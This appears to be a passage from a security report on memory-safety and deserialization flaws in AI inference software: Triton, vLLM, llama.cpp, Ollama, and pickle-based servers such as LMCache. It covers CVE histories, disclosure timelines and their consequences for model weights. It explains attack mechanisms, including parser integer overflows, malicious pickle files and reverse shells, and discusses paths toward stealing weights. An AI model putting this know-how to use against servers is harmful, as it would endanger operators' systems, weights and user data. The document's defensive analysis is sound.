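The Zero Day Initiative published advisories on several of the contest's Triton flaws in August. One advisory credits the two members of the winning team with finding an out-of-bounds write in the messages between Triton's processes. Another describes an out-of-bounds read in the code that loads data from shared memory, and a third describes an error message that reveals sensitive information. An attacker who combined such flaws could run code as root, the account with full rights on a Linux system. Wiz's chain used very similar flaws, and the error message may well be the same one. Several skilled groups examined Triton in the same few months and found flaws in the same component.

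NVIDIA's bulletin came out 81 days after the contest began, but some of the fixes were available earlier. Based on the version numbers in AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* and a companion notice, six of the 17 flaws were already fixed in release 25.05 and two more in 25.06. The remaining nine, including all of Wiz's and Trail of Bits' findings, were not fixed until 25.07. Until then, an operator's main protection against these nine was whatever limited an attacker's access to Triton.

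### NVIDIA's bulletins by class

The table sorts NVIDIA's August and September 2025 flaws, and those published between 24 March and 14 July 2026, by class. The August classes come from Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025082211* (2025) and its companions *SB2025082221* and *SB2025082124*, which together cover all 17 flaws. The 2026 classes come from *Triton Inference Server*, an online list of the server's CVEs.

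| Class of mistake | August 2025 | September 2025 | March–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack or heap buffer overflow | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Other out-of-bounds write | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Double free or use-after-free | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integer overflow, underflow or faulty conversion | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Race condition | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Exhausted memory or other resources | 2 | 0 | 7 |
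| Division by zero, unhandled error and similar | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Sensitive error message | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Improper input validation | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Access control or authentication | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Path traversal | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Command injection | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 5 | 25 |

Counted strictly, 9 of the 22 flaws from August and September 2025 are memory errors (the first four rows). The total rises to 15 with the five integer errors and the September flaw that NVIDIA classified as access control but described as memory corruption. Integer errors are hard to classify because their consequences vary widely. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for August describes two as causing a segmentation fault and denial of service, while Cybersecurity Help warns that another could let a logged-in user run code.

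CVE-2025-23317, a heap overflow in the HTTP server, has the most explicit description of a takeover in the August batch. According to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability catalogue, an attacker could use the overflow to start a reverse shell, in which the compromised machine connects to the attacker and carries out the commands it receives.

The September bulletin includes a flaw, CVE-2025-23316, that leads to the same result without a memory error. An attacker could run code by manipulating the model name in a request to Triton's model control interface, which loads and unloads models. This is command injection, in which a program builds an operating system command from text that includes user input, and the system treats part of that input as a command. GCVE gives the flaw a score of 9.8, and CISA judged that attackers could automate it, though it knew of no exploitation at the time. A memory-safe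 language would not prevent this flaw, because the program makes no invalid memory accesses. NVIDIA fixed it in release 25.08.

Only 3 of the 25 flaws from 2026 are memory errors on the strict count. NVIDIA may have removed many of the easier ones in 2025, or researchers may have moved on to other kinds of bug, but the counts don't show which. The only one of the 25 with a critical score is an authentication bypass, which is listed first of eight flaws in Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051916* (2026). It might lead to code execution, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207*.

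Path traversal, in which a file name causes a program to open files outside the intended folder, also matters for weights. Debian's *CVE-2026-47487* describes a later flaw of this general kind, in a Triton plugin, that lets a user read or change files outside the model repository. Someone might use such a flaw to copy a file without corrupting memory or running any code.

NVIDIA has continued to find and fix flaws in Triton. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) refers to a Triton bulletin dated 18 August 2026, and a second Canadian notice refers to another dated 8 September.

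There is no public evidence that attackers have used any of these flaws. heise online's *AI Tools* reported no indications of attacks when NVIDIA patched five of them in spring 2026. Radical Notion's *nvidia Triton Inference Server Vulnerabilities* counts 49 CVE records since 2024, none of which is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws or has a known public exploit. The claim that none has a public exploit is doubtful, because Trail of Bits published a short program that crashes the server.

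### Memory errors beneath vLLM's Python

vLLM's best-documented memory errors are in native code that its Python code calls. The first, CVE-2025-62164, involves prompt embeddings. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else with it. vLLM can accept these numbers directly from a client in place of text, in the form of a saved PyTorch tensor.

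PyTorch can save space by storing a tensor in sparse form, which records only the nonzero values and their positions. To convert it to an ordinary tensor, PyTorch reserves memory for the full array and writes each value at its recorded position. If a position lies outside the array and nothing checks it, PyTorch writes the value elsewhere in memory. The sender chooses both the value and the position, so this error is particularly useful to an attacker. *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, the entry in NIST's National Vulnerability Database, lists the flaw under four classes, including out-of-bounds write and "write-what-where condition".

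Since version 2.8.0, PyTorch has checked for invalid positions only if a program enables the check. vLLM's code did not enable it. The code checked that the client had sent a tensor of a permitted numeric type and then used PyTorch to convert it. Yang and colleagues built PHOENIX to find mismatches of this kind.

In their advisory, which OSV's *vLLM deserialization vulnerability leading to DoS and potential RCE* reproduces in full, the maintainers warn that anyone with access to the interface could crash the server and might be able to run code on it. The flaw affects versions 0.10.2 and 0.11.0, and the maintainers issued a partial fix in 0.11.1. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), that fix only switched the feature off by default, and the code for multimodal embeddings (those that represent images or other media) still lacked the check until version 0.13.0. Operators who had switched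 the feature back on were still exposed.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-22778, is in how vLLM handles images and video, and the maintainers report that it lets an attacker run commands on the server. The first part of the flaw is a leaked memory address. When a client sent an invalid image, the Python imaging library PIL produced an error message containing the address, which vLLM returned to the client. The leak weakens address space layout randomisation, a defence that hides where things are in memory. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* reports that it reduces the number of possible guesses from 4 billion to about eight. The second part is a heap overflow in a JPEG 2000 decoder in the native libraries that vLLM uses to read video.

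GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8. vLLM does not require a login by default, and even on servers that require a key, one route let the attack through before vLLM checked the key. But the flaw affects only servers that run a video model. The maintainers fixed it in version 0.14.1.

The address leak is an ordinary logic flaw, and it was only partly fixed. Aizen, in *incomplete CVE-2026-22778 fix leaks PIL repr addresses via the Anthropic API router*, found that the maintainers had added a filter for memory addresses at four places in the code that imitates OpenAI's interface. Error messages that took other routes, including the one that imitates Anthropic's interface, still contained addresses. Aizen rates this as medium severity, which seems fair, since an attacker would need another memory error to use the address.

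A count of vLLM's memory errors based only on NVD's CWE classes would miss two of these entries. NVD lists CVE-2026-22778 only under insertion of sensitive information into a log file, whereas GitLab also lists the heap overflow. For the follow-up to the prompt embeddings flaw, NIST's analysts recorded that they had too little information to assign a class.

vLLM also has GPU kernels of its own, in CUDA C++, and two flaws from 2026 are in these. OSV's *vLLM GGUF Kernels* describes a kernel that unpacks compressed weights from GGUF, a model file format. The kernel stored the tensor's size in too small a number, so for very large tensors it filled only part of the output. The rest still held whatever had been in GPU memory before, possibly including data from other users' requests. In the other case, Red Hat's *Bug 2515383 (CVE-2026-73558)* (2026), an integer overflow could make a kernel read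 another user's input from the same batch. As a result, part of one user's output could appear in another's response, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*.

Automatic bounds checks might not have caught the second flaw, because all the requests in a batch can share one large array, and an index that belongs to the wrong user is still within the array. Rust's default release builds let integers overflow without an error and check only whether the resulting index is within bounds. Both flaws put users' data at risk much more directly than the weights.

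Other vLLM flaws are logic errors rather than memory errors. GitLab's list includes one in the code for a particular multimodal model. That code fetched any web address a user supplied, so an attacker could make the server send requests to machines inside the company's network. The maintainers had fixed the same mistake elsewhere in vLLM, in three earlier advisories, but not in this code. Flaws in which a server unpickles messages from other machines also come from misplaced trust in those messages rather than from memory errors.

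### What a repository's main language leaves out

An attacker can reach more memory-unsafe code through vLLM than GitHub's language breakdown suggests. The breakdown shows that vLLM's repository is mostly Python, but it covers only the files in that repository. vLLM also installs PyTorch and video libraries, which are separate projects. In both CVE-2025-62164 and CVE-2026-22778, the code that writes out of bounds is in one of these other projects.

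Code size is also a poor measure of exposure. The CUDA kernels are a small part of vLLM's code, but much of the data in every request passes through such kernels. A large Python module that reads configuration files at startup may never process untrusted input.

The same problem arises with other memory-safe languages. FuzzingLabs, one of the teams at Pwn2Own, also studied Ollama, a program for running models locally whose control software is written in Go. *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo, 2025) describes how the Go code accepted oversized fields in a model file and passed them to a C++ engine, which did not check them and overflowed a buffer. Ollama's developers removed the bug two weeks before the contest, while reorganising their code.

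Python still helps because it gives programmers no way to reserve stack memory, so vLLM's own request-handling code cannot contain the mistake that Trail of Bits found in Triton. However, Python web servers often use a C library to parse HTTP. A more useful description of a server's exposure would list the native libraries that process untrusted input under a particular configuration. For a vLLM server that accepts only text, that list would exclude the video decoder and the prompt embeddings code.

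### From each flaw to the weights

The table compares the main flaws by who can reach them and how far the published evidence goes.

| Flaw | Who can reach it | Furthest published result | Effect of memory-safe code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23310 and 23311 (Triton) | Anyone who can connect | Crash | Prevents the corruption |
| CVE-2025-23317 (Triton) | Anyone who can connect | NVIDIA describes a reverse shell | Prevents the overflow |
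| Wiz's chain (Triton) | Anyone who can connect, if the Python backend is in use | Wiz describes a takeover, details withheld | Makes the last stage harder |
| CVE-2025-23316 (Triton) | Anyone who can reach the model control interface | NVIDIA describes code execution | None |
| CVE-2025-62164 (vLLM) | Users of the interface | Crash, possibly code execution | Prevents the out-of-bounds write |
| CVE-2026-22778 (vLLM) | Anyone who can connect, if the server runs a video model | Maintainers report code execution | Prevents the overflow but not the leak |
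| CVE-2026-73558 (vLLM) | Users in the same batch | One user's data in another's response | Possibly none |

None of these reports describes anyone reading a model's weights or copying them to another machine. This is only weak evidence that those steps are difficult, because researchers normally stop once they can run a command.

An attacker's code could probably read the weights easily, particularly if it ran as root, as in the Zero Day Initiative's advisories. Operators often run Triton in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine. Wiz has found ways to escape NVIDIA's containers, but a thief would not necessarily need to escape, because the model is usually available inside the container.

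Getting the weights out is harder if the operator restricts outgoing traffic. A reverse shell needs a connection from the server to the attacker, and an inference server rarely needs to open connections to the internet. The main exception is fetching images and videos from addresses that users supply, and an operator can move that task to a separate machine.

Frontier companies seldom disclose which software serves their largest models, so it is unclear how many of these flaws ever applied to them. Customers' requests would normally pass first through a gateway, which would probably stop most of the Triton attacks at the first step if it required an account, rebuilt each request before forwarding it and blocked the control interfaces. It would do less against CVE-2026-22778, because a company whose model understands video has to let customers' videos through and decode them. The company could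 limit the damage by running the decoder in its own process, away from the weights.

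## llama.cpp and the GGUF model file format

Triton and vLLM are mainly for data centres. Someone who runs a language model on a laptop, a phone or a small office server is more likely to be using llama.cpp, an open-source library in C and C++. It loads the model, converts the prompt into tokens and does the arithmetic on the main processor or a GPU. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) of the data security company Cyera name Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All among the products that build on it, along with several Android apps and hundreds of smaller projects. They believe llama.cpp powers most local use of language models, though they give no figure.

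A flaw in llama.cpp can therefore affect many products at once, and the library contains a lot of memory-unsafe code. Debian, which hosts a copy of the source, counts about 354,000 lines of C++, 51,000 of C and 30,000 of Python in a version from early 2026. That is 24,000 more lines of C++ than in a version from the end of 2025.

### What a GGUF file tells the loader

llama.cpp reads models from files in a format called GGUF. These files contain numbers and text but no instructions for the computer to run, unlike pickle files. An attacker who wants to do harm with a GGUF file has to find a mistake in the program that reads it.

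A GGUF file's header contains the format version, the number of tensors and a set of metadata entries. Each string is stored with its length, and each array with the type and number of its elements. After the header comes a list of the tensors, with each one's name, dimensions, data type and the position of its data in the file. The loader uses these values to work out how much memory to allocate and when to stop reading.

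To see how this goes wrong, suppose a computer stored sizes in 8 bits, so that it could count only to 255. A file declares 44 metadata entries, each of which takes up 6 bytes in memory. The loader needs 44 × 6 = 264 bytes, but the result wraps around to 264 − 256 = 8, so it reserves only 8 bytes. The count itself is still 44, so the loader then writes all 44 entries. The second entry runs past the end of the reserved block, and by the last one the loader has written 256 bytes outside it. Real computers use 32 or 64 bits for sizes, so the count has to be much larger, but whoever makes the file can choose any number that the format allows.

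Tensor shapes cause the same problem, since the loader multiplies the dimensions together and then by the number of bytes per element. It finds the bytes per element by looking up the number type in a table. If the file gives a type that is not in the table and the loader does not check, the lookup itself is out of bounds. A careful loader compares the tensor's size with the file's, as in the earlier example, and also checks that each product will fit before multiplying.

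### Overflows in the GGUF parser since 2024

The first version of the parser did almost none of this checking. In *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, Archibald describes five heap overflows that the data company Databricks reported to the developers on 23 January 2024. Four came from multiplying an unchecked count (of metadata entries, tensors or array elements) by the size of one item, and the fifth came from adding one to the length of a string. Both operations can wrap around to a small number. Another flaw was in the table lookup for types. Archibald considered the overflows fairly easy to exploit, since the file's author controls much of what ends up in neighbouring memory. The developers merged fixes for all of the flaws within six days.

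More overflows of the same kind have turned up since. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-53630* describes one in the parser's main loading function. The developers fixed it but overlooked some places in the same file, according to *CVE-2026-27940*, a March 2026 entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. They fixed a similar overflow in build b8146. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-33298* describes a third, in which certain tensor dimensions made llama.cpp calculate a size far smaller than the tensor needed.

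The severity scores for these flaws depend on assumptions about how the file arrives. The 2025 overflow has a score of 8.9, on the assumption that an attacker can reach it over a network without anyone's help. That fits a service that lets strangers upload models. The flaw in the size calculation has a score of 7.8, on the assumption that a user has to open the file, which fits a person who downloads a model.

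In May 2026, an anonymous author posted six more suspected flaws to the public oss-security mailing list on the day they found them (*Security Advisory*, 2026). The post is a weak source because it gives no CVE numbers and the flaw it rates as critical depends on an overflow that occurs only on 32-bit systems. Its comparison of the project's Python and C++ GGUF parsers is still useful. The Python parser reportedly lacks the C++ parser's limit on the number of dimensions. As a result, it tries to read an enormous amount of data, which may exhaust the machine's memory, whereas the same omission in C++ could corrupt memory.

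### Cyera's ten CVEs

Tokarev and Itach looked for flaws at three boundaries where outside data or calls reach llama.cpp's C++ code: the metadata in model files, the life cycle of llama-server (the web server that comes with the library), and the Android bindings through which Java or Kotlin apps call the library. The audit led to ten CVEs, published in August 2026. The table groups the best-documented flaws by boundary, with an extra row for one that fits none of the three. The Android flaw has a separate number and is not among the ten.

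| Boundary | Flaw | Class | CVSS score | State in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | CVE-2026-43629 | Integer overflow leading to a heap overflow | 9.2 | Unpatched |
| Files | CVE-2026-43630 | Out-of-bounds read | 6.3 | Patched |
| Server life cycle | CVE-2026-43631 and 43632 | Use-after-free | 9.2 | Unpatched |
| Android bindings | CVE-2026-70640 | Use-after-free | 7.3 | Partly patched |
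| Calls from other programs | CVE-2026-43627 | Integer overflow in an allocation size | 8.5 | Unpatched |

The two file flaws in the table are in code that restores a saved session, not in the GGUF parser, but this code also trusts numbers in a file. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026), an attacker needs permission to write to the folder where the server keeps these sessions. A score of 9.2 seems high given that requirement. The out-of-bounds read in OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* has the same requirement and can put memory addresses into the server's logs, which would help an attacker exploit one of the other flaws.

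INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43627* (2026) describes a flaw in a function that other programs call to reserve memory for a batch of tokens. The fifth unpatched flaw is probably an integer underflow in the sampler, the code that picks each output token, because MITRE's *CVE-2026-43628* lists Cyera's own patches as the mitigation.

The server flaws come from an option that unloads the model after a period of disuse to free GPU memory for other programs. When a request arrives, one thread (a part of the program that runs alongside others) checks that the model is loaded and then starts reading the request. If the main thread unloads the model before the first thread finishes reading, the first thread uses the model's vocabulary after the server has released its memory. The developers introduced this flaw with the option in December 2025, and only servers that use the option are exposed.

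INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43631* (2026) lists remote code execution as the outcome, but Tokarev and Itach stopped short of that. On Linux, about one attempt in 100 made the server read from an address they controlled. To take over the server, they would have had to bypass address space layout randomisation and build a convincing substitute for the missing vocabulary.

They got further on Android, where they report running code with the app's permissions. The project's sample app kept its pointers to the model in global variables shared by all threads. If a user left the chat screen while the model was still working, one thread could free memory that another was using. The developers replaced this code in build b7446, but many apps had already copied the sample and did not get the change automatically. The replacement still has no locks in its C++ layer. Its Kotlin layer runs some calls one at a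 time, but this doesn't help if other native code in the app calls the library directly.

### Reporting flaws to a volunteer project

Tokarev and Itach reported their first flaw, in the batch function, in July 2025. The maintainers closed that report without a fix in January 2026, and did the same with the report on the server flaws around May. The researchers had asked MITRE for CVE numbers in October 2025 but received only request numbers. In May 2026 they turned to VulnCheck, a company that can assign CVEs itself, which reserved CVE numbers for all ten flaws. When the researchers checked the code again on 1 June, five of the ten flaws were still there, and they eventually published their own patches for those five.

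The lack of a CVE matters because companies use automated scanners to find software that needs updating, and many scanners rely on the CVE catalogue. A company could have run a vulnerable build for months without a warning.

This account comes from Cyera, and the maintainers may remember it differently. The maintainers are volunteers, and their policy asks researchers to allow at least 90 days for a fix. At the end of 2025, llama.cpp's *Security Policy* still allowed AI-generated reports if the reporter disclosed the AI use and reviewed the result by hand. By early 2026, the maintainers refused reports written entirely by AI and required each report to include a working demonstration of the flaw. They also stopped treating denial of service, experimental features and the server's web interface as security matters. ngxson gave part of the reason in the discussion of one change, saying that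 some features are only for use on a person's own machine and that the maintainers did not want people to report problems in them as vulnerabilities.

It is less clear whether flaws in llama-server count as vulnerabilities. ngxson wrote that the security programme should cover servers on public networks, and cited a flaw from that month as an example. Debian's *llama.cpp* (2026) describes it as an out-of-bounds write that occurs because the server does not validate one field of a request. But under llama.cpp's policy, people should not use llama-server at all on an untrusted network, and issues covered by that part of the policy do not count as vulnerabilities. The server also does not require a login by default. ngxson suggested a simple fix, which is to make users set a key before they open the server to other machines.

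### The RPC server and CVE-2026-137567

The maintainers warn more firmly about the remote procedure call (RPC) server, an optional component that spreads a model's work across several machines. A remote procedure call lets one program run a function in another. The server has no login, so anyone who can connect to it can send it work. In the project's documentation, the maintainers describe it as a proof of concept and "fragile and insecure".

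The llama.cpp RPC server has a long history of memory errors. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-42479* describes one from August 2024, with a severity score of 9.8, in which the server accepted a pointer from the client and wrote to the address it contained. In April 2025 the project's founder added a warning against using the RPC server or llama-server on untrusted networks (Gerganov, *security : add note about RPC and server functionality*, 2025). In July 2025 Chris Rohlf, writing on the blog Root Cause, found the code that reads messages mostly sound and considered the design the bigger problem, since the server has neither authentication nor a sandbox. Rohlf also noticed that the project's public fuzzing programs did not test the RPC server.

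Researchers repeatedly found flaws in llama.cpp in 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* describes a flaw that made the server skip all bounds checks for one kind of tensor, letting an attacker read and write any of the program's memory. The developers fixed this in build b8492, and fixed a use-after-free, described in Averlon's *CVE-2026-39909*, in build b8585. Two more entries followed in August and September. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) covers values that the b8492 fix left unchecked, and Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* covers a failed assertion, which would normally only stop the server. GitHub automatically closed both reports because nobody had responded.

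CVE-2026-137567, from November 2026, resembles the flaw in NVD's entry. When copying tensors, the server skipped its bounds check in one unusual case, which let an attacker write outside the intended memory. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.3 and lists a crash and code execution as outcomes. It affects builds b11450 to b12657, so it entered the code well after the developers had fixed the earlier flaw.

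The disclosure went much better this time. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the developers released the fix in build b12658 on 24 November, two days before VulnCheck published the flaw. Nobody had reported an attack or published a working exploit. On 21 November, the developers had also fixed a flaw that let anyone who could reach llama-server exhaust its memory, even though their policy does not treat denial of service as a vulnerability.

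The flaw does not affect most llama.cpp users, because they never start the RPC server. Rewriting the server in a memory-safe language would probably have prevented most of these errors, but the server would still carry out work for anyone who could connect, much like TensorFlow's cluster server. Keeping it on a closed network protects against known and unknown flaws, as long as no attacker is already inside. Faisal points out that operators often run it on internal networks that more people can reach than the operators realise.

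### Bleeding Llama

In February 2026 Cyera reported an out-of-bounds read in Ollama's Go code that could expose the data of all of a server's users. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) gives the flaw, CVE-2026-7482, a severity score of 9.1 and estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. Some of those servers may already have had the fix.

The flaw is a real case of a tensor declared to be larger than its file. Ollama can convert an uploaded GGUF model from one number format to another, usually to make it smaller. For each tensor, the Go code multiplied the dimensions in the header to get the number of elements, then passed that number and the address of the data to a C function. The function converted that many elements even if the file held fewer, and Ollama saved the result as part of the new model, including any memory read from beyond the end of the data.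 An attacker could then have Ollama upload that model to a server of their choice.

The leaked data could include other users' prompts, the instructions that operators give their models, and environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys. The attacker did not need to run code on the machine or log in. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notes that Ollama has no authentication on the functions that create and upload models.

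Ollama's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1, which compares the number of elements with the size of the data before converting anything. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, dates the release to 25 February, but the CVE did not appear until May. According to Cyera's timeline, Ollama asked the researchers to request the number, MITRE had not resolved the request after almost two months, and Echo, another company that assigns CVEs, then assigned one within days. The researchers had warned Ollama that users would not know the update was urgent unless it was labelled as a security fix. NewMaxx also recommended that Windows users switch off Ollama's automatic updates because the updater had unpatched flaws, but switching them off made it even harder to stay up to date.

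### How safe languages inherit errors

Go's automatic bounds checks use the buffer's length, but a C function usually receives only an address and a number. To pass the address, Ollama's programmers used Go's "unsafe" package, which turns off the usual guarantees. According to Cyera, the flaw is in the only place where Ollama uses the package. This supports the NSA's view that marking unsafe code shows reviewers where to look.

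The C function used the address and number its caller gave it, so replacing it with Rust code that accepted the same two values would not have fixed the problem. The interface would have to change so that the caller passes the length of the data along with its address, and the function can check the number against that length. The overflow that Ventuzelo described in Ollama also began when Go code passed on a field from a model file without checking it.

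The Android flaw shows a different way to inherit a memory error. Java and Kotlin release an object's memory only when the program can no longer use it, but they do not manage memory reserved by a C++ library. An app stores the address of that memory as an ordinary number, and neither language prevents one thread from calling the library to release the memory while another thread is still using it.

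A fix in llama.cpp can protect the many products that include it, but only after each product updates its copy. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, advises organisations to start by finding out which of their applications contain the library.

### The consequences for model weights

Most people who use llama.cpp or Ollama run open-weight models, which anyone can download, so an attacker who breaks into such a system gains little by copying the weights. The more valuable targets are the users' data, the access keys on the machine and the machine itself. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* make the same distinction for models that run inside the browser. The developers try to prevent code execution and leaks of user data, but accept that they cannot hide the weights from the person whose computer runs them.

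Some organisations have private weights on these systems, typically an open model further trained on their own documents. They should worry about missing login checks at least as much as about memory errors, because a function that uploads models for anyone who asks endangers private weights even if every bounds check is correct. An attacker may also want to change weights instead of copying them. INCIBE lists corrupted weights as one possible result of the overflow in saved sessions, and a model with altered weights could give wrong answers without any obvious sign of a break-in.

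A company that develops closed models probably does not serve its largest ones with llama.cpp, so these flaws matter to it mainly when its staff load files from outside. If a researcher opens a downloaded model in a desktop application and the file exploits an overflow in the parser, the attacker's code runs with the researcher's permissions, which may include access to internal checkpoints. llama.cpp's maintainers recommend running untrusted models in a sandbox, which works best if it has no access to the company's network or credentials. They also recommend comparing a download's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) with a known value. This detects changes made to the file after publication, but does not protect against a malicious publisher.

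Companies that write their own loaders can make the same mistakes with counts and shapes. The files they load normally come from their own training runs, so an attacker would first need a way to alter one, and someone who can do that may already be able to read the weights.

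## Pickle and safetensors: code execution when a model is loaded

Pickle is Python's format for saving objects, and a pickle file can contain instructions that Python carries out while loading the file. So unlike a GGUF file, a pickle file can do harm even if the program that reads it has no bugs. PyTorch and many programs built on it save models with pickle. Flaws of this kind have some of the highest severity scores in machine learning software. Python is already memory-safe, so moving to a memory-safe language would not prevent them.

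### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle saves a Python object as a short program for rebuilding it, and Python runs that program when it loads the file. This lets pickle store objects as different as a list of numbers and a whole model with its layers and settings, without a fixed layout for each kind. Most of the program's instructions are harmless, such as one that collects the last few items into a list. But one kind of instruction calls a function, and the file supplies both the function's name and its arguments.

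Suppose a training script saves the date it finished, 5 December 2026. Pickle writes the name of Python's date class, the numbers 2026, 12 and 5, and an instruction to call the class with those numbers. When another program loads the file, Python imports the class and calls it to recreate the date. An attacker can write a file that instead names a function for running operating system commands, and Python will import and call that function in the same way, without any out-of-bounds memory access.

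In *CVE-2025-23298*, Girnus (2025) describes this as a feature of pickle because it lets complex objects control how Python saves and restores them. Girnus adds that the attacker's command can run before Python loads any weights, so inspecting the model afterwards is too late.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months. It also cites figures from Protect AI, a company that scans models on the site. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and flagged 51,700 models as having unsafe or suspicious content. The number of flagged models is a poor measure of how many attacks there are, because scanners also flag harmless files.

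### NVIDIA Merlin and malicious checkpoints

Girnus's team at the Zero Day Initiative found a typical case in Transformers4Rec, a library in NVIDIA's Merlin software for recommendation systems. The library's function for restoring saved checkpoints, used to resume training or deploy a model, called PyTorch's loader without restrictions. A malicious checkpoint could therefore run code with the permissions of the program that loaded it, which in production may be root permissions.

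Girnus calls the flaw, CVE-2025-23298, critical but gives no CVSS score. The Zero Day Initiative reported it to NVIDIA on 22 May 2025 and published an advisory on 13 August. NVIDIA fixed it with a new loader that accepts only approved classes.

If a company's training cluster loads its checkpoints with unrestricted pickle, someone who can write to the checkpoint folder can run code on the machines that hold the weights. An attacker with write access can often read the folder too, and so may not need the flaw to steal the weights. The flaw would help someone who can write to one checkpoint folder but can't read the company's best model.

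### ShadowMQ: pickle over the network

Servers that use pickle for messages have the same problem, and an attacker does not have to persuade anyone to open a file. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* says the company's researchers first noticed this in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack received messages from other programs through the ZeroMQ library, using a convenience function that unpickles each one on arrival. It required no login, so anyone who could connect could run code.

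The researchers then found nearly identical code in several other inference servers, because developers had copied files between projects, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a server for language models, begins with a comment that its developers adapted it from vLLM. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) dates Oligo's report to November 2025 and gives two scores for the Meta flaw, 6.3 and 9.3.

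More cases followed in 2026. The table combines Oligo's findings with later entries, including those for LightLLM (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26220*, 2026), SGLang (Orca Security's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities*), KTransformers (OSV's *CVE-2026-26210*, 2026) and LMDeploy (VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*).

| Software | CVE | Date | CVSS score | Fix or affected versions |
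|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | 6.3 or 9.3 | JSON replaced pickle |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | Oligo gives none | A new default engine |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | 9.3 | Authentication of messages |
| Modular Max | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | Oligo gives none | MessagePack replaced pickle |
| LightLLM | CVE-2026-26220 | February 2026 | 9.3 | Affects 1.1.0 and earlier |
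| KTransformers | CVE-2026-26210 | April 2026 | 9.3 | Affects versions through 0.5.3 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059 and 3060 | 2026 | 9.8 each | No fix when Orca published |
| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-76850 | August 2026 | 9.3 | Affects versions before 0.16.0 |
| LMCache | CVE-2026-105192 | October 2026 | 9.8 | MessagePack replaced pickle |

Switching to JSON or MessagePack removes the cause, because neither format has an instruction for calling a function. NVIDIA's engineers instead made TensorRT-LLM check an authentication code, which a sender can calculate only with a secret key. This weaker fix blocks outsiders, but an attacker who has taken over one machine in the cluster probably has the key.

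Several of the 2026 flaws are in code for splitting a model's work between machines. In LightLLM and LMDeploy, for example, one group of machines can read the prompt and another can write the answer, and the two groups exchange messages. LMDeploy checked that each message was of the expected type, but only after unpickling it.

Oligo's researchers found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to inference servers in production. They don't say how many of those servers used pickle. They also report that Sarathi-Serve, a research server from Microsoft, remained vulnerable and had no CVE.

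### LMCache

LMCache stores intermediate results so that servers such as vLLM don't have to process the same text twice. It can run as a separate server that several machines share. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the software company JFrog disclosed a flaw in this server on 7 October 2026. The server had no login and unpickled part of a message before checking the message's type, so a single message could run code.

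By default, the server accepts connections only from its own machine, which limits the danger considerably. But operators must change that setting to share a cache between machines, and the project's example for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, opened the server to every network it was connected to. LMCache also ran as root in the official container images.

The flaw affects versions from 0.3.9, released in October 2025, through 0.5.5. No fix was available when JFrog published, but OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists one in version 0.5.6 by 16 October. Besides replacing pickle, the developers changed the example to accept only local connections and stopped running the containers as root. OffSeq lists the flaw under missing authentication (CWE-306), but the LightLLM and LMDeploy entries are under deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502). A count by CWE class would therefore put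 flaws with the same cause in different categories.

An attacker who compromised LMCache would first reach data from users' prompts. They could get the weights only if the cache server shared a disk or machine with the model, or if they found a way from the cache server to the machine that holds the model.

### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

PyTorch's developers can't easily abandon pickle, because people have saved so many models in it. Instead, they added a setting called `weights_only`, which makes PyTorch read pickle files with a restricted loader that accepts tensors and simple types such as numbers and text, and refuses to import anything else. Loading a file that imports a function for running operating system commands therefore causes an error. The developers made this mode the default in version 2.6, released in early 2025.

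The mode protects only programs that use it. It is off by default in older versions of PyTorch, and programmers can still turn it off in newer ones. Users may not know whether a library they rely on, such as Transformers4Rec, loads models with the mode on.

Digregorio and colleagues raise a different objection. To run a model, the user needs its weights and also code that defines its layers and how they connect. An attacker who supplies both can put the malicious commands in the code instead. This is a smaller problem for a company that loads its own models, since it already has the code.

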